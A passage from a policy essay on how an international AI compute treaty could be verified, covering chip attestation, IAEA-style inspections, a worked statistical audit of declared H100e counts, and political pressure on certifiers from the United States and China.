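Their report describes two technical methods. One uses confidential computing, a feature already in some leading AI chips that lets a chip prove what program it ran without revealing the data. The other adds recording devices to the network between chips. In both, the operator produces a short code, like a fingerprint, that commits it to a particular set of data. The operator later takes the data to a neutral data centre that the rival states built and guard together. Software there confirms that the data match the code and checks them against the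 treaty's rules, without revealing either side's secrets to the other.

Harack and colleagues think the network devices might take only months to design and install, while entirely new chip features would take years. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, some experts estimate that hardware checks that would work between states could be developed in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others consider them totally impossible.

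The invented trigger would need both kinds of verification, but at different times. The certifier needs only a count to decide whether a state has more than 1 million H100e, and inspectors could do that now. Once a state is above the trigger, monitors have to recognise training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the tools for that are unfinished. Until they are ready, the treaty would have to depend heavily on people. Baker and colleagues list whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence as the methods that need the least preparation. Whistleblowing, though, depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on whether those people can lie undetected.

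### How the nuclear agency evaluates a state

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, combines reports with inspections. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes how it reaches a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. Its analysts compare three streams of information:

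- what the state reports;
- what the agency's own inspectors find;
- everything else, such as news, scientific papers, trade data and information from other states.

The operator of each facility lists all its nuclear material by type, quantity, form and location. The agency compares the list with its own measurements and calculates whether any is missing. A separate database gathers public information twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each item by hand.

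Until 1991 the IAEA mostly inspected what states declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared facilities. After this failure, the IAEA asked states for wider access and began to judge each country as a whole. Even before then it was better placed than the IMF because it had inspectors, but like the IMF it could miss what states did not report.

Krawec considers which of the IAEA's tools could work for AI. An inventory of the hardware in each data centre would most closely match the nuclear lists, but Krawec thinks its feasibility is low because nobody has the authority to demand one. A public database of AI news, patents and chip shipments could begin without any government's consent. Chips would be easier to audit than uranium in one respect, because inspectors can trace a serial number but not a particular kilogram of powder. However, inspectors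 would find it harder to judge a chip's purpose, since the same chip can serve a hospital or a weapons laboratory.

### Who employs the inspectors

States can inspect each other or give the job to an international organisation. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 proposal by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari published by Uppsala University, examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors in 47.4 percent of cases and bilateral treaties in 4.9 percent. In nearly all the other bilateral cases, the two states inspected each other.

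The proposal gives two plausible reasons for the difference. Two states can organise mutual visits, but a hundred would struggle to, and a government finds it harder to dismiss the findings of neutral officials as political. The numbers are weaker support for a new inspectorate than they look. Because there are only 99 mechanisms in all, the 4.9 percent can represent at most four cases. More than half of the multilateral cases also had no institutional inspectors. The data cover only what governments agreed to, so they cannot show which inspectors caught more violations. If an AI treaty began as a deal between the United States and China, the same pattern would suggest that they inspect each other.

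The Uppsala paper proposes an organisation with three layers. A monitoring network would continuously collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely, and others when the data looked odd or a state asked. Certain anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. The paper includes this last layer because states have tended not to demand such inspections when a great power protects the suspect.

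Inspectors would be difficult to recruit. Those at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to the proposal, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The pay gap matters less for counting chips, which a trained auditor could do, than for judging whether a training run is dangerous.

### Turning site visits into a national total

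An inspector can count the chips in a building, but the hypothetical trigger applies to a whole country. Statistical rules link building counts to a national total. With a common definition, every inspector knows whether to count chips still in crates. The certifier can choose sites at random from the state's register and use sampling theory to estimate the error in the total. The inspections provide evidence that does not come from the government.

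The MIRI draft would need less auditing of reported figures, since monitors at every cluster could add up their own counts. But its timetable allows two years to find the smallest clusters, and governments might at first accept only a limited number of visits. A sampled audit could work under those conditions.

In this invented example, a state declares 940,000 H100e at 246 sites. Six are large campuses, and the other 240 hold 1,000 H100e each. Inspectors visit every campus and a random sample of 40 smaller sites.

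| Type of site | Sites | Declared (H100e) | Sites visited | Found at those sites (H100e) | Estimated total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large campuses | 6 | 700,000 | 6 | 721,000 | 721,000 |
| Smaller sites | 240 | 240,000 | 40 | 44,000 | 264,000 |
| All sites | 246 | 940,000 | 46 | 765,000 | 985,000 |

The campuses need no estimate because inspectors counted everything there. The 40 smaller sites they inspected averaged 1,100 H100e each, 100 more than declared, so the estimate for all 240 is 240 × 1,100 = 264,000. The audit raises the state's total from 940,000 to 985,000.

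The estimate for the smaller sites depends on which 40 the inspectors happened to visit. Its standard error, the usual measure of that uncertainty, is

*N* × (*s* ÷ √*n*) × √(1 − *n* ÷ *N*),

where *N* is the number of smaller sites, *n* is the number visited, and *s* is the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the counts. If *s* is 300 H100e, the standard error is 240 × (300 ÷ √40) × √(1 − 40 ÷ 240), or about 10,400. A 95 percent margin is roughly twice that, so the national total is 985,000 give or take 20,000.

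The range runs from 965,000 to 1,005,000 and includes the trigger. If the certifier used the upper end, the stricter duties would apply. The state could object by inviting inspectors to 60 more sites. If the average and spread stayed the same, the margin would shrink to 11,000 and the range would be 974,000 to 996,000, below the trigger. A state that was really below the trigger would have a reason to ask for more inspections.

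Sites have to be chosen at random, and the list kept secret until shortly before each visit, or the state could prepare those sites for inspection. Even then, a sample is better at finding widespread errors than isolated ones. If ten of the 240 smaller sites were badly misreported, 40 visits would have about an 84 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only one were, the chance of visiting it would be one in six.

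A sample also covers only the sites on the register. Suppose the state really has 1,050,000 H100e, because another 65,000 are at a military base that it never declared. The larger audit would still put the state below the trigger, and its small margin of error would not reflect the undeclared chips. To detect them, the certifier would have to compare the audit with supply records, much as the IAEA checks whether nuclear material is missing.

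Suppose records from chipmakers and foreign customs services imply that the state should have 1,060,000 H100e, give or take 30,000. That is 75,000 more than the audit's figure. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the gap is √(30,000² + 11,000²), or about 32,000, so between 43,000 and 107,000 H100e are unaccounted for. The certifier would have good grounds to demand an explanation and, failing that, a challenge inspection. This comparison would miss smuggled chips that don't appear in any records.

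### Pressure on the people who certify

Someone still has to certify the figures. IMF economists have graded data generously, partly because they need the government's cooperation on the next visit. A certifier whose findings triggered inspections would face much stronger pressure to be generous.

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report is a warning that pressure can distort figures even inside the institution that compiles them. It ranked about 190 countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company, and many governments prized a high rank. The Bank paused the report in August 2020 and later confirmed irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. A 2021 review by the law firm WilmerHale found that senior Bank officials had pressed the report's staff in 2017 to improve China's position. The staff revised some of the answers behind the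 score, and China rose from 85th in a draft to 78th in the published report, the same rank as the year before. Chinese officials had complained about the rankings, and the Bank was asking its members, including China, for more capital at the time.

WilmerHale attributed part of the pressure to Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive. Georgieva, who headed the IMF by the time of the review, denied acting improperly. The IMF's Board examined the matter and decided that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role. The Bank stopped publishing *Doing Business* in September 2021.

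China got a better rank without needing a vote or a veto. The pressure reached the staff through their own superiors, who wanted something else from China. A compute certifier could easily face the same pressure. In the MIRI draft, the members of the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, pay for the technical body, appoint its director-general and can recall that person at any time. The certifier would be safer if members committed its budget for several years and its head served a single fixed term.

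A government can also put pressure on its own statisticians. Andreas Georgiou, a former IMF economist, took over Greece's statistical agency in 2010 and oversaw the final correction of the false 2009 deficit figure. Prosecutors accused him of harming Greece by exaggerating the deficit, although Eurostat accepted the figures. Courts dismissed that accusation more than once, but in 2017 a court gave him a suspended two-year sentence for sending the figures to Eurostat without first getting his board's approval. European statistical principles leave such decisions to the head of the statistical office.

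Greece's supreme court annulled Georgiou's conviction in September 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026). Even though he won, other statisticians could reasonably conclude that correcting a national figure might lead to years in court. The risk also exists in large countries. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics on the day it published weak employment figures.

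A compute treaty would depend on officials like Georgiou, since outsiders can only audit what somebody has recorded. The MIRI draft already forbids states from dismissing, prosecuting or otherwise punishing people who report false declarations in good faith, and it explicitly covers public officials. It also requires other parties to offer these whistleblowers asylum. A treaty could extend the ban on punishment to statisticians who correct an earlier figure as part of their ordinary work.

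Large members have a more direct form of influence at the IMF. The United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes and China about 6 percent, while Argentina and Venezuela, the two countries the Board has censured over data, each have less than 1 percent. Large members may have had fewer breaches, so this doesn't prove that the Board spares them. Neither the United States nor China could block a finding of breach alone, because a finding needs only a majority of the votes cast. But the Managing Director has to bring the case first, and may hesitate to start one against a member whose support the IMF needs.

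China's currency is the best-known example of this difficulty. The IMF completed no yearly review of China between 2006 and 2009, while the two disagreed over whether the IMF should call the exchange rate misaligned. In the latest review, IMF staff were freer to publish their own estimate of China's government debt, because no obligation depended on that estimate.

### If the state were the United States or China

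The hypothetical trigger of 1 million H100e would hardly test a certifier's independence from either country, because both are well above it. A second trigger could, for example if heavier duties began at 2.5 million H100e. China's industry ministry announced the equivalent of about 2.2 million for June 2026. If the certifier added 500,000 for smuggled chips that it could not find in the official count, China's total would be about 2.7 million, above the second trigger.

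China could reply that its total already included those chips, and it might be right. The certifier would ask to see the returns from data centres, and China could refuse on security grounds. American officials would press for a finding against China, and would suspect the certifier of weakness if it accepted the official total. If the United States were the suspect, the roles would be reversed, and the certifier would have no official total to start from.

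Under the MIRI draft, challenge inspections would not settle the dispute, because the Executive Council has to approve each one by consensus, and the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own sites. Smaller states would have no such veto and would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. The Chemical Weapons Convention also gives states the right to demand a challenge inspection, but they appear never to have used it. The American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

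The draft makes up for the veto in two ways. Routine monitoring at registered clusters would continue without a vote. The technical body would also have to give the United States and China everything it learned, so that each could compare the records with its own intelligence. For those two countries, the certifier would be more a supplier of evidence than a judge. This arrangement is realistic, but other states would have to trust conclusions drawn from records that only the two largest powers had seen in full.

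A stronger treaty would take the decision away from the council and base it on the certifier's published method, and would count a state that refused a visit as above the trigger. Automatic inspections like those in the Uppsala proposal would serve the same purpose, as long as the council could not change the rules during a case. Governments do not seem close to accepting this. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

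Even a treaty without vetoes could not force a great power to open a data centre, but it could let the other side respond in kind, as with published figures. If China turned inspectors away from a site, the United States could suspend visits to its own sites of similar size until China let them back in. China could do the same if the United States refused an inspection. This would not deter a government that valued keeping its site secret more than inspecting the other side's sites.
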